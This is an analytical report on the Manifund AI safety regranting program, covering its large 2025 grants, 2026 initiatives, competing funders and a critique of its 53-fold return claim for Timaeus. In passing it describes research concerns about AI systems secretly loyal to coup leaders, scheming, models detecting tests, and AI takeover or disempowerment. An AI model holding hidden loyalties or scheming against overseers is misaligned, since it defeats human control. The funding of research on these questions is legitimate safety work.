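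His second-largest grant was $60,000 for Asterisk magazine's fellowship for people who want to blog about AI, to which Chen added $10,000. Nanda thought the project lacked other funding because it had "fallen through the cracks of the existing funding ecosystem", not because other funders had turned it down for a good reason.

Hobbhahn intended to fund research on scheming. Judging by their titles, five of his grants were for that or for related questions, such as whether models can tell when someone is testing them. Those five grants totaled only $18,000, less than he gave Lightcone in a single donation.

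### Forethought and the other large projects

Manifund does not appear to have reviewed the 2025 grants as it did the earlier ones. All six successes in its 2026 appeal date from July 2023 to August 2024. Most of the evidence about the large 2025 grants is therefore the recipients' plans and the regrantors' reasons for supporting them.

Forethought received $365,000 from five regrantors in February 2026, more than twice as much as any other project in the cycle. Led by the philosopher Will MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Max Dalton, it studies how humanity should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. One of its main subjects is AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses AI systems to seize power. A coup can fail if the soldiers and officials it depends on refuse to take part, but AI systems secretly loyal to its leader would not refuse. Forethought therefore wanted to develop ways to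 check models for secret loyalties. Its other plans for 2026 included work on what character AI systems should have, whether people could make deals with AI systems to reduce the risk of a takeover, and who should govern space.

Forethought told Manifund that it expected to hire at least three researchers and that extra money would let it hire more and run fellowships and events. $365,000 would employ about two researchers for a year at the rates Apollo expected to pay in 2023. Forethought had published more than 20 papers in its first year and, by its own assessment, its research had informed AI companies' plans. All of this work came before the grant.

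Perez, who leads a research team at Anthropic, offered some support for the claim. He gave $100,000 and wrote that Forethought was among the biggest influences on his safety research, raising subjects that he and some of his collaborators hadn't considered. This is the kind of firsthand knowledge that regranting is supposed to use. Bates, who gave $50,000, thought Forethought was at least somewhat short of money. But Forethought had raised $5.2 million in the previous twelve months, so the regrantors added about 7%. Longview and Coefficient Giving had also both endorsed it and recommended it to other donors, so Perez's praise, though it may have been well deserved, added little to what the main funders already believed.

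Lyptus Research, the Sydney group, is a much younger organization. In April 2026, Becker gave it $150,000, three-quarters of his original budget, as bridge funding to keep it running until it finds longer-term support. No one else contributed through Manifund. Becker had assessed its leader, Sean, before and thought his original opinion had held up well. Becker's first budget had been too small to pay someone to start an organization, but by 2026 he could pay for most of one himself.

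Leech made a similarly concentrated bet on a feature film. He gave $97,000 in August 2025, and Chen gave $3,000. The film is meant to warn about gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose control of their future as AI systems take over work, culture and government, without any sudden rebellion. Leech wrote that the filmmakers made some of the only AI art he admired, and he confirmed their claim that using AI made their work more than ten times cheaper than traditional production. Chen was encouraged by the director's earlier work with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to Manifund, Leech used to produce Patel's podcast, which may be how he knew about the costs.

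According to the proposal's title, the grant pays for the film's development, so it may be some time before anyone sees the film. Its effect on AI safety will also be hard to measure. Even if many people see it, few will be able to act on what they learn, and those who can may already know the argument. But gradual disempowerment is hard to explain because it has no single dramatic event, and a good story might explain it better than a research paper.

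AI Digest, which was already well established, received $97,000 from four regrantors, including $72,000 from Becker in four payments between July and December 2025. Becker was mainly interested in its Agent Village, where viewers can watch several AI agents pursue open-ended goals together. Most benchmarks use self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, but Becker wanted evidence of how AI systems behave "in the wild", where a task may depend on other people and have no clearly correct answer. Chen valued the team's ability to build good software, and Nanda wanted an updated version of AI Digest's explainer on how fast AI is improving. Becker paid in stages and could have stopped if the work disappointed him, so his three later payments are modest evidence that he remained satisfied.

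One of the large projects received $80,000 for "acausal research and interventions". Acausal reasoning applies when, for example, two copies of the same program in separate rooms must each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each would earn more by cheating, whatever the other did. But the copies reason identically, so if one decides to cooperate, it can expect the other to do the same, even though neither can influence the other. Some researchers think advanced AI systems may face similar choices involving distant civilizations or other AI systems they can never contact. An AI system that reasons badly about such choices might give in to imaginary threats or miss chances to cooperate. The recipients wanted to make sure that AI systems "don't mess up acausal interactions".

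Larsen gave $40,000, Mangla $30,000 and Kidd $10,000. Larsen thought the team included some of the clearest thinkers on the subject, and said several people he trusted had given it good references. The field has few experts and they mostly know each other, so even unanimous references may come from people who share the same assumptions. Larsen paid his last $10,000 in January 2026, seven months after his first grant, which suggests he still thought the work worthwhile. An ordinary funder would probably have trouble defending this project to its donors. If the question turns out to matter, the project will be a good example of work that regrantors can fund and committees can't.

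### How well the large grants fit the program's aim

In its 2025 announcement, Manifund said that regrantors would seed early-stage projects with $5,000 to $50,000. Most grants above $5,000 were within that range. But several regrantors could support the same project, so spending was more concentrated than the individual grant sizes suggest. The eight projects that received the most money got at least $70,000 each and together accounted for 56% of the cycle's funding.

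Grants above the range can still fit the program's purpose, because an early-stage project may need more than $50,000. The grants to Lyptus and the film fit it well. Forethought is the clearest example of a poor fit. Manifund had advised regrantors that an organization that has raised more than $1 million should already be known to the large funders. Forethought had raised five times that in a year, and Lightcone had also raised more than $1 million. Together they received $500,000, a quarter of all the money in the cycle.

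Nanda's grant to Forethought shared most of the features Chen had noticed in the earlier grants. It was large, it went to an organization with plenty of support, and it came from someone with a demanding job. The one improvement was that four other regrantors contributed, though Nanda gave more than half the money.

Chen had defended such grants in advance, arguing that a regrantor may sometimes be right to spend everything on one bet and that an organization with a good record may make better use of extra money than a new one would. Chen also argued that the busiest people are often busy because they are good at their jobs. These points may all apply to Forethought, and Nanda broke no rule. But donors who only wanted to support a well-known organization could have given to Forethought directly, and Manifund had told them it was looking for projects the large funders would miss.

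$200,000 would have paid for about 17 more grants of the average size of Nanda's others. He would have had to find and assess those projects while leading a research team at Google DeepMind, and some would probably have been worse than the ones he had already chosen. He could also have left the money for another regrantor, such as Kidd, who spent slightly more than $200,000 on all 36 of his projects.

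## 2026: new programs and a more crowded field

Regrantors now provide a minority of the money that passes through Manifund. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that donors on the site gave about $5.9 million to 144 projects in 2025, and $7.05 million to about 167 projects between January 1 and November 1, 2026. The 2023 total was $2.06 million. Regrantors gave about $843,000 in the first half of 2026 and, judging by Manifund's running totals, roughly $500,000 since then, so they probably account for about a fifth of the year's money.

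Manifund does all this with the equivalent of about two full-time staff because other people choose the projects. A larger total therefore adds checks and bank transfers but few decisions about merit. Large grants also take less work per dollar than small ones, and one outside fund has been making many of them.

### The Tactical Opportunities Fund

JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment company BlackRock, founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2023. He pools money from several donors and tries to fill gaps that can't wait for slower funders. The fund has about one staff member and reports raising more than $30 million and making more than 150 grants since September 2023.

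Manifund is only one of the channels Zhang uses to pay people, but his fund accounts for a large share of the site's grantmaking. In 2025 it made 17 grants on Manifund worth $1.75 million, about 30% of the year's total. By November 1, 2026, it had made another 28 worth $2.77 million, or 39%. These grants average about $100,000, roughly seven times the average regrant in the 2025 cycle.

The fund has no open application, so Manifund suggests that people who want its money post a proposal on Manifund and hope that Zhang sees it. The fund may therefore give applicants a better reason to post there than the regranting program does. But Manifund gets two-fifths of its money from the fund, so it would shrink quickly if Zhang chose another way to pay.

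Some of Zhang's deals are investments or loans rather than grants. Manifund lists a $400,000 investment in Equistamp, which tests AI models; a $350,000 investment in Seldon, which supports AI safety startups; and a $400,000 loan to Ink & Switch, a software research lab. Ink & Switch welcomed the loan because its team could work "instead of constantly juggling cash-flow".

A company might need something other than a grant, because a grant gives the funder no share in the company. If a charity grants a startup $400,000 and someone later buys the startup for $10 million, the owners keep the whole price, although the charity helped build the business. If the charity had instead paid $400,000 for a tenth of the company, it would get $1 million back. A loan suits an organization that needs cash now but expects income later. The charity gets its money back if the borrower can repay, but it gains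 nothing extra if the borrower becomes very valuable.

Manifund prefers to fund companies through investments and loans rather than grants, especially for sums of $100,000 or more, and argues that this encourages them to spend carefully. Its general policy is to return any proceeds to the account of the regrantor who made the deal, so the same money can support another project. But most startups fail, and a company with investors may have to put paying customers ahead of safety work that doesn't sell.

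Donors can also promise to pay for a specific result. In one such agreement, a donor offered The New Critic $10,000 for three long essays. The donor risks less than with a grant because he pays for finished work, but the writers must support themselves some other way until they deliver it.

Chen has extended this interest in companies to his own program, Surplus, a three-month incubator for software startups that aim to benefit the public. Manifund runs it with its workspace, Mox, and announced in the summer of 2026 that Chen had raised $1.5 million for the first group and interviewed 20 founders. He argued that charities can buy services from companies as well as invest in them, so new AI safety money should create customers for useful software.

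### The grantmaking.ai round

Anton Makiievskyi, previously one of Manifund's most generous individual donors, put up $1 million for the site's largest new experiment, a grant round run by grantmaking.ai. Manifund houses the project, and Chen advises it.

In *We're building grantmaking.ai* (April 2026), Matt Brooks, who leads the project's engineering, described a plan for a public database with a profile of every AI safety organization and independent researcher that needs money. Recipients would keep their own profiles up to date, and experienced reviewers would publish their favorite projects and explain their choices. A donor with $500,000 could then quickly find perhaps 15 projects that several trusted people recommended and that still needed funding. Brooks argued that each new donor now has to piece this information together from private conversations.

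The grant round was a way to test the idea and fill the database. Applicants could ask for $5,000 to $50,000 and didn't need a legal entity, because Manifund made the payments. Manifund regrantors Kidd, Leech and Abramovitch reviewed the applications. Manifund's *grantmaking ai* lists Leech's interests as "critiques, critiques of critiques, evals, sensemaking, and weird maybe-cool ideas". Recipients had to post public updates every quarter and report any other funding they received during the round.

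The organizers received 581 applications and screened out 143. Reviewers endorsed 91, but the $1 million covered only 33, or about 6% of all applications. The average grant was $30,303, so funding the other 58 endorsed projects at that average would have cost about $1.76 million more.

All three reviewers were already choosing projects on Manifund, so the round didn't bring in new judges. It gave applicants a deadline by which someone had promised to read their proposal, which Manifund normally doesn't offer. The reviewers could see one another's scores, which the organizers had considered hiding, so their opinions may not have been independent.

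When Brooks announced the plan, a commenter asked whether he had analyzed its possible harms, since it might affect the whole field. Brooks replied that poor reviews might steer money to harmful projects, that public criticism could hurt people, and that applicants might turn the site into a popularity contest. He thought effort and experimentation could keep these three risks under control. He had not yet decided how to handle negative comments, but was considering showing them only to verified funders.

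Brooks had hoped to give away about $1 million a month if the first round went well. In a retrospective published on August 14, the organizers said they had "many ideas for the future" but expected to need time to settle their plans. By November 1 they had not announced a second round. The funded projects are only a few months old, so it is too early to tell whether the reviewers chose well.

Manifund's 2026 total probably includes this $1 million. If so, the Tactical Opportunities Fund and grantmaking.ai together provided more than half of the $7.05 million, and the rest of the site moved about $3.3 million in ten months, compared with about $4.2 million in all of 2025. That is about the same monthly rate, so Manifund's growth in 2026 came from the two large users.

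Abramovitch also leads a smaller Manifund program, the Falcon Fund, which opened in April 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 431*, it offers early-stage animal welfare grants of $25,000 to $150,000, makes decisions in under a week, and is particularly interested in how advanced AI will affect animals. By late September, the fund had given $140,000 to five projects.

### Trace and the Funder Bulletin

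In August 2026, Manifund also launched Trace, a database that combines public records of AI safety grants, including those made by other funders. By November it covered more than 800 funders and more than 4,900 grants, which totaled $3.5 billion and dated back as far as 2007.

The Funder Bulletin is a shorter guide to 13 of the main funders, with their budgets, staff numbers and instructions for applicants. It also corrects the public record on Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, whose own grants database omits $160 million to Resolution and more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems. The database total therefore seriously understates Coefficient Giving's funding.

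Both resources are incomplete because funders keep some information private. Trace estimates that the Tactical Opportunities Fund has given $47 million, well above the "more than $30 million" that the fund reports raising, and itemizes only 9% of it. The Bulletin's totals are often best guesses and count some money twice, such as when the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes a grant through Manifund. Still, an applicant without contacts can now find out in an hour which funders take applications and how long they expect to take. In 2023, applicants learned this mostly from friends in the field.

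### The plan for regranting in 2026

In August 2026, Manifund asked donors for at least $2 million for another year of AI safety regranting, with a target of $5 million. With $2 million, it would give 10 to 15 regrantors $100,000 each and later add to the budgets of those who were making exciting grants. With $5 million, it might give $200,000 each to 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each to 20 others. These starting budgets total $4 million, which would leave $1 million for later increases. The usual 5% contribution to Manifund's costs would be $100,000 if it raised $2 million and $250,000 if it raised $5 million.

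Manifund defended its use of part-time grantmakers by arguing that "many people's first $100k of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100k". Most people in the field know of a few good projects that nobody else has noticed, but even a full-time grantmaker eventually uses up their best ideas. This is a reason to give many people small budgets, but a larger group will probably include more regrantors who, like three of those appointed in 2025, never make a grant.

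In a later post, Manifund named 34 people it would like as regrantors, 15 of whom had held budgets before. If it raised $2 million, it hoped to give each of them $50,000, a total of $1.7 million. The original appeal had proposed using the same money for fewer than half as many regrantors, each with twice the starting budget.

The list also shows Manifund trying to fund work outside technical research. It includes Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who has helped pass state laws on AI safety, and Michael Trazzi, a former filmmaker who organizes protests against the AI race. Because charities face limits on lobbying, Manifund may have to examine Calvin's and Trazzi's recommendations more closely than it would a grant for interpretability software. The list also includes former recipients such as Jesse Hoogland, Long and Joseph Bloom.

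Manifund has also become more open to professional grantmakers. It now wants to invite people from Coefficient Giving, Longview and Macroscopic, because they come across grants too small or too strange for their employers. The same reasoning applied to O'Gara, who made no grants in 2025.

*An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* gives Manifund a mixed assessment. It praises the team and the website but complains about inactive regrantors and calls the choice of regrantors "extremely variable". One pick it objects to is evidently Tamay Besiroglu, who left Epoch to found Mechanize, a company that the reviewer thinks advances AI capabilities. The review also criticizes Manifund for not making clear to applicants that their proposals might never be evaluated by anyone with a budget, and for publishing no figures on how hard it is to get funded. The grantmaking.ai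 round shows that Manifund could publish such figures. For ordinary proposals, it would have to count those that expired without a pledge, which would be discouraging but useful to someone deciding where to apply.

Manifund also invited people with at least $50,000 to give in 2026 to become self-funded regrantors. They decide how to spend their own money, and Manifund handles the paperwork and payments. This isn't regranting in the sense Manifund used in 2023, because the donors don't delegate their decisions to anyone else. It could bring in a lot of money, but it doesn't help donors who know too little about AI safety to choose grants themselves.

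When Manifund published its list, many of the people on it had agreed to take part, but Manifund was unsure whether many of the others were interested. By December 2026 it had apparently not announced how much it had raised for the program or whom it had appointed.

### Faster and larger rivals

By late 2026, a researcher who needed $10,000 within a month could apply to several funders, some of which had published better evidence of their speed than Manifund had.

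| Program | Size of grants | Time to a decision | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund regrants | Mostly $5,000 to $50,000 | Days, once a regrantor recommends the grant | $2.0 million in the 2025 cycle |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | 5 days on average | $3.5 million in 1,181 grants |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | Up to $200,000 | 12 days on average | $5.7 million in 95 grants |
| SFF speculation grants | Limited by each volunteer's budget | As little as a week | Budgets totaling about $20 million |
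| Lightcone Commons | No standard size | About two months in the first round | About $45 million expected in the first round |
| Transformative AI Fund | $10,000 to $150,000 | 6 to 8 weeks, currently longer | About $0.9 million to start |

BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work in AI safety, is Manifund's closest competitor for small grants. Its Rapid Grants take about 15 minutes to apply for, average about $3,000 and can pay for travel or events, as many of Kidd's grants do. BlueDot made only 27 grants before 2026, worth about $12,000 in total, but it made 104 Rapid Grants in the 17 days before November 1, compared with 146 grants by Manifund's regrantors in 15 months.

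Unlike Manifund, BlueDot measures its average time from the application, so a stranger knows roughly how long the wait will be. BlueDot has about 20 staff and has raised $71 million, including $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving also handed BlueDot its program for people changing careers. Someone who can get a plane ticket from BlueDot within a week is less likely to care about a Manifund regrantor's opinion. But BlueDot's applicants all depend on one organization's view of what is worth funding. If it turns them down, they can still apply on Manifund, where they need to convince only one regrantor.

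The combined budget for SFF's speculation grants has also grown, from $4 million in 2022 to about $20 million, ten times what Manifund's regrantors spent in the 2025 cycle. About 40 volunteers now hold budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each. SFF reports that more than 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. The share of all applicants who receive one may be lower, because a speculation grant guarantees an application a place in the round, and applications without one may never be evaluated.

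Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, announced Lightcone Commons in July 2026. It uses a version of SFF's process that several funders can share. Each funder states how much they value additional money for each organization, and the funders then take turns giving to their best remaining option. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that applicants have to answer only four questions. Funders pay 3% to the platform and 2% to the evaluators, the same 5% total that Manifund asks for.

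The first round was large but slow. Applications closed on August 23, and by November 1 Lightcone Commons had published no list of recipients, although some had evidently heard by then, including Manifold Markets, Chen's earlier company, which reported a $275,000 grant. Habryka wants to hold a round every month, with decisions in two to three weeks. He has also invited "direct grantors" to make immediate grants on their own authority, to be repaid from the next round. If this works, Lightcone Commons will offer both regranting and committee funding.

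Lightcone Commons also imports applications from Manifund, so a proposal posted on Manifund can reach funders on both sites. Manifund tried to choose regrantors who weren't already evaluators at Lightcone Commons, and only Habryka and Richard Ngo appear on both lists. The two programs therefore partly cooperate, and Manifund may find it useful to be where a project gets its first $10,000 before asking for more.

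The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the LTFF in August 2026, is for now a weaker competitor. Its only full-time employee, Lowe Lundin, is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. It has about $0.9 million from the LTFF and is looking for more funding, and by November it had not published any grants. The LTFF's own grantmaking had already fallen from $5 million or $6 million a year through 2024 to $1.2 million in 2025, when Manifund moved about five times as much. Sempere had suggested in 2023 that Manifund might outdo EA Funds, and on this measure it did, though largely because of the LTFF's decline.

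Manifund tells applicants in a hurry to try BlueDot and the Tactical Opportunities Fund. Speed no longer distinguishes it as clearly as it did in 2023, and its budget is tiny compared with the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving plans to devote to catastrophic risks in 2026. Unlike these other funders, Manifund offers a public page where an applicant can ask for any sum at any time and anyone can fund the request.

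### Money from AI company employees

All these programs have been preparing for more donors. Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI care about AI safety and own shares they can sell once their companies go public. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reported a projection by Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, that wealth from AI would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That figure covers all causes and depended on both companies going public. Anthropic had done so by late November.

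Even a small part of that sum would overwhelm the people who now decide where AI safety money goes. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that there are only 30 to 60 of them worldwide. If money becomes plentiful, a regrantor's $10,000 is less likely to determine whether a project happens, because someone else would probably fund it. But a regrantor's ability to recognize a good project becomes more valuable, because donors won't be able to investigate every project they could fund.

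Manifund is trying to turn the new donors into regrantors. Many of its best regrantors have been AI company employees, who had good judgment but, until recently, little cash. In 2026 it planned to ask them to supply part of their own budgets. Leo Gao, an AI company researcher, was the first to try this, with a microgrant program. He asked Chen for help with the logistics, launched it the same day and soon made ten grants of $10,000, mainly for technical work. He invited "unusual ambitious ideas" that other funders might hesitate to support.

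These donors understand the technology unusually well, but their wealth depends on how well their employers do. Some of the organizations they might support, such as Apollo, test those companies' models. Employees who fund a critical evaluation may be acting against their financial interest, and those who decline may not be sure whether that interest influenced them. Manifund's public record would at least show which projects they funded, though not which ones they avoided.

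The money may also arrive faster than some fields can use it. In *The Flood*, Leicht warns that only a handful of organizations in Washington are ready to spend large donations on AI safety policy. If donors give everything to those few, opponents may unite against them, and candidates may avoid the subject. He would rather donors build up a wider range of groups first. Regrantors like Calvin and Trazzi could help find such groups while they are still small, although Manifund can't fund political campaigns.

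A fall in AI share prices would affect nearly everyone in the field at once. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years, and collected comments from about five people. One passed on an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and would have guessed higher. Chen suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz, who fund much of the field, are also heavily invested in AI. Small organizations that had grown on donations from AI company employees might then lose them just as the larger funders were cutting back, much as applicants lost funding after FTX collapsed. Another commenter thought this might matter less than it seems, because AI safety funding would be much less useful if AI had stalled.

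## How far Manifund's account of its record holds up

Manifund's boldest claim about how well its regrantors have chosen concerns Timaeus, the research group that merged into Resolution in 2026. According to Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), the group's 2023 donors would have made 53 times their money if Timaeus had been a startup. The regrantors' share alone would have been worth more than Manifund's whole regranting budget to date.

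### The 53-fold return

The calculation starts with the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023, about $143,000 of it from regrantors and $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). In 2026 Coefficient Giving awarded Resolution $160 million. Manifund credited Timaeus with a fifth of that, $32 million, and divided it by $599,700 to get 53. It then multiplied the regrantors' $143,000 by 53 to get $7.6 million, compared with $5.2 million for all its regranting.

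Donors don't receive shares, so Manifund had to assume that donations in 2023 and 2026 bought the same fraction of a project. If the 2023 donors had bought a tenth of Timaeus for their $599,700, the whole project would have been worth about $6 million. If a tenth cost $32 million in 2026, the whole would be worth $320 million, or 53 times as much. Using any other fraction for both years gives the same multiple. Manifund disclosed this assumption, and also that it treated all of a year's donations as one funding round.

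Manifund called the 20% credit conservative, and the table shows how much depends on it. The last column counts only the $108 million base grant, because the other $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs.

| Credit to Timaeus | Return on the full grant | Regrantors' stake, full $160 million | Regrantors' stake, $108 million base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 times | $1.9 million | $1.3 million |
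| 20% | 53 times | $7.6 million | $5.16 million |
| 50% | 133 times | $19.1 million | $12.9 million |

Timaeus would need about 14% of the credit for the full grant to cover the $5.2 million. If only the base grant is counted, 20% of the credit would fall just short.

Timaeus arguably deserves more than 20%, since it supplied four of the seven founders. In its launch announcement, Resolution said it expected the reputations of Geoffrey Irving and Daniel Murfet to attract leading theorists, and Murfet came from Timaeus. But Irving leads the organization, and most of its planned research areas are outside Timaeus's specialty. If neither group could have won the grant alone, each could claim that all $160 million depended on it. No percentage is clearly right, and the plausible ones differ by a factor of ten.

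Manifund also left out dilution. When a startup sells new shares, its earlier investors own a smaller part of the company. On Manifund's assumptions, Timaeus sold the same fraction of itself again in 2024, 2025 and 2026. If it sold 20% each time, the first donors would have kept 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of their original stake. Their return would fall from 53 to 27, and the regrantors' stake would be worth $3.9 million. At 10% a year, it would be worth $5.6 million. So even with the 20% credit and the full $160 million, this one grant would not pay for the whole program if Timaeus sold more than about 12% of itself each year.

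### Whether later funding measures impact

Nearly all of the return comes from a single decision, Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution. By Manifund's count, Coefficient Giving gave Timaeus about $3.5 million in 2025. A calculation at that point would have shown a return of about six times and valued the regrantors' stake at roughly $840,000. The Resolution grant raised that value ninefold within a year. The grant was around four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it launched as a nonprofit, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Resolution reported that only six weeks passed between its first conversation with Coefficient Giving and the confirmed grant, and that it had no other funder yet.

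A startup's share price reflects the profits that investors expect after costs, whereas a grant pays for the costs themselves. If Resolution needed only half as much computing power for the same research, it could ask for less money, and Manifund's method would show a lower return. Part of the base grant won't pay for Resolution's own work, because it includes a small budget for grants to other researchers.

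The grant shows that a well-informed funder has high hopes for Resolution, but most of the research hasn't happened yet, so the grant can't show that it succeeded. Resolution described its plan as a set of bets, "all of which could fail". Raising money for AI safety has also become much easier since 2023, so part of the 53-fold return probably reflects richer funders rather than a better project.

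The method also rewards regrantors for finding projects that Coefficient Giving will like. This makes some sense, since a good early funder should notice promising people before a large foundation does. But Manifund also wants regrantors to find projects that the foundation would miss or can't support. SaferAI, the French policy group, could not take Open Philanthropy's money, so it could never produce a return like Timaeus's, however much good it did. The $600 that Ryan Kidd gave for a poster presentation in Tokyo would also count for almost nothing, even if the trip started someone's career.

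### What would have happened without the grant

A donor should care whether someone else would have funded the same work, even though an investor in a successful company makes the same profit whether or not someone else would have bought the shares. If SFF would have funded Timaeus anyway, the regrantors' money only allowed the work to happen sooner.

Richardson, who then worked at Manifund, thought it "probable" that Timaeus would have found its later funding without the regrantors. Suppose there was a 20% chance that it would not have. Even at Manifund's own valuation of $7.6 million, the regrantors' contribution to its existence would then be worth about $1.5 million. That is more than ten times what they gave, so the grant could easily have been excellent. But for it to cover the whole $5.2 million, that chance would have to be about 68%, which is hard to reconcile with Richardson's view.

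The remaining benefit is the months that Timaeus gained. Manifund argues that these months are very valuable, citing the forecast AI 2040, in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead when it fully automates its research. If safety researchers are racing such a company, a project that starts three months earlier might finish in time to matter. But a head start in 2023 doesn't necessarily last until then. Resolution attributed its timing to recent advances in AI, including better coding agents since late 2025. Resolution might have launched in the same month if Timaeus had started a little later, though with less research to build on.

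Manifund's calculation also counts all of 2023 as one funding round, so it gives no evidence that the regrantors' speed was valuable, although Manifund drew that lesson from it. SFF's money arrived in the fall, after the regrantors', but it earns the same 53-fold return under Manifund's method, which would make SFF's $455,000 worth $24 million now.

The calculation also treats all four regrantors alike. Marcus Abramovitch admitted that he could not judge the theory behind the project, yet his $10,000 earned the same return as Evan Hubinger's $100,000. So did the money from Kidd and Rachel Weinberg, and Manifund later explained that they had relied on Hubinger's endorsement. Manifund would like donors to give more money to people whose earlier grants had the best returns. If donors used this calculation to choose them, they would reward regrantors who followed someone else's good judgment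 as much as the person who made it.

One reader sent the argument to a donor who was letting money grow in donor-advised funds before giving it away. Timing matters to such a donor, but in 2023 he could not have known which small project would become part of Resolution. He should compare the growth of his investments with the return on an average early grant, which Manifund has not estimated.

The commenter on the EA Forum copy of Manifund's post who wanted large funders to repay small ones thought this would help only if small funders were faster and did more good per dollar. The commenter had also read that SFF evaluators were less likely to support a project if they expected Coefficient Giving to fund it. Repayment would remove that reason to hold back, but it might also draw small funders toward projects that would be funded anyway, where their help makes the least difference.

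### Apollo and the problem of shared credit

Manifund was more cautious about Apollo Research, which had about $2 million before the regrantors gave anything. It still estimated a return of about ten times, based on its guess that Apollo raised roughly $20 million in 2026. The method used for Timaeus gives a little over eight times, dividing that $20 million by Apollo's disclosed 2023 funding of about $2.4 million.

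Apollo raised the 2026 money for a company, so the investors may have wanted profits as well as safety. The regrantors had made grants, which don't normally give the funder shares.

Other funders could claim the same success. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* (2023) records a startup grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023, over four times what the regrantors gave. That grant would have earned the same return as theirs, so Apollo is a poor example of regrantors beating a large foundation. Another funder gave Apollo's co-founder Marius Hobbhahn $30,103 in July 2022 for independent research alongside his PhD. The grant's page, *Marius Hobbhahn*, lists the founding of Apollo among its outcomes. If each funder counts the whole success in its own record, donors will greatly overestimate what the field has achieved.

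### Six successes out of 201 projects

In its 2026 appeal, Manifund argued that when a few big wins can make up for many failures, a handful of good results "can prove the value of our program". The six successes it listed cost about $741,000. By July 2026, according to Manifund, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants to 201 projects, totaling $5.1 million. Those six successes account for about 15% of the money.

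It would be unfair to expect results from all of the rest, because about $2.0 million of it went out in the 2025 cycle and some of those projects have barely started. The six successes received 24% of the roughly $3.1 million that regrantors gave before then, which is a respectable share if they are as good as Manifund believes.

Still, a few successes can't prove much without the results of the other grants. Venture capitalists also rely on a few big winners, but their investors see the return on the whole fund, including the companies that failed. If 200 projects each had a one-in-200 chance of becoming part of something as large as Resolution, a funder who backed them all without any special skill would have a 63% chance of at least one such success. To show that regrantors choose well, Manifund would need evidence that they find more winners than other funders do with similar money.

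Manifund warned donors not to judge a fund by the well-known organizations it has supported, because the first donation to MATS, the research training program, did far more good than another would now. That warning also applies to Manifund's own list, particularly to Apollo.

#### The grants that did not fit

Richardson's 2025 review is more balanced. He chose three grants he liked, to Timaeus, ChinaTalk and Gavin Leech's review of AI safety research, and three he thought fit the program poorly, to Epoch AI's confidential benchmark, Dan Hendrycks's publishing platform and SaferAI. The second three totaled $550,000, nearly three times as much as the ones he liked. Readers can't infer an overall success rate from six grants he picked himself, and he described the review as "low-confidence, hot takes".

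He was mostly judging whether a grant needed a regranting program, not whether the project did well. He thought Hendrycks's platform could succeed, but wrote that he would be less optimistic about continuing the program if regrantors mainly used it to fund their own organizations. Austin Chen explained in the same review that Manifund wanted evidence that money was reaching projects that would not otherwise have received it. This is a better standard than whether a project later raised money, and Apollo would have struggled to meet it.

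Chen also listed warning signs, such as a grant of at least $100,000 from one very busy regrantor. Hendrycks's $190,000 grant for the WMDP benchmark, a test of AI models' hazardous knowledge, has all of those signs, and Manifund now advertises it as a success. The signs may still be useful, because one such grant can turn out well even if most don't. Chen acknowledged that most regrants come from a single regrantor. He also admitted that famous regrantors make it easier for Manifund to raise money, so it has a reason to keep them even if less famous people would make better grants.

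Together, the 2026 list and the 2025 review leave out about $1.8 million of the money regrantors gave before the 2025 cycle. Neither includes the brain-computer project that had not started months after receiving $30,000. Manifund's general praise for its past regrantors also covers three people who made no grants in the 2025 cycle, so it is weak evidence of how well regrantors choose.

#### Asking an AI system to rank the grants

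Manifund used a ranking by Claude Cowork, an AI tool, to help choose the six successes. It thought the tool did "a pretty good job" and published the full ranking as a spreadsheet, but it did not explain why it skipped the tool's sixth and seventh choices.

The tool had the advantage of considering every grant, which Manifund's small team would have found tedious. But successful organizations leave much more evidence online than a researcher who quietly changed fields. By 2026 that evidence included Manifund's own praise for Timaeus and ChinaTalk, so the ranking may partly reflect Manifund's opinions. Manifund's approval of the ranking doesn't rule this out, because Manifund would naturally agree with a ranking based on its own opinions.

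A simple check would be to have the tool rank the projects using only the proposals and the regrantors' original comments, with names removed, and compare that ranking with the one made in hindsight. If the two rankings were very different, the successes were probably hard to predict. The tool might still recognize some well-known projects from their descriptions, so the check would work best on obscure ones.

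### Part-time grantmakers and professionals

Manifund claims that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional's last $100,000. That is a sensible comparison for a donor deciding where to send another $100,000, but it doesn't mean that amateurs are better on average.

Manifund's early grants give some support to its account. Regrantors with starting budgets of only about $50,000 started funding ChinaTalk, Rob Long, Joseph Bloom and Neuronpedia. These grants totaled about $73,000, a tenth of the money in the grants Manifund lists as successes, and Hubinger provided part of the ChinaTalk money. New regrantors may also try harder, and Joel Becker writes in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* that he did.

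However, some regrantors never spend their first $100,000, as the three inactive ones in 2025 showed. Manifund's larger plan for 2026 would also give proven regrantors four times as much to start with as the others. Manifund evidently expects that giving a good regrantor a second $100,000 will achieve more than giving the same amount to someone new.

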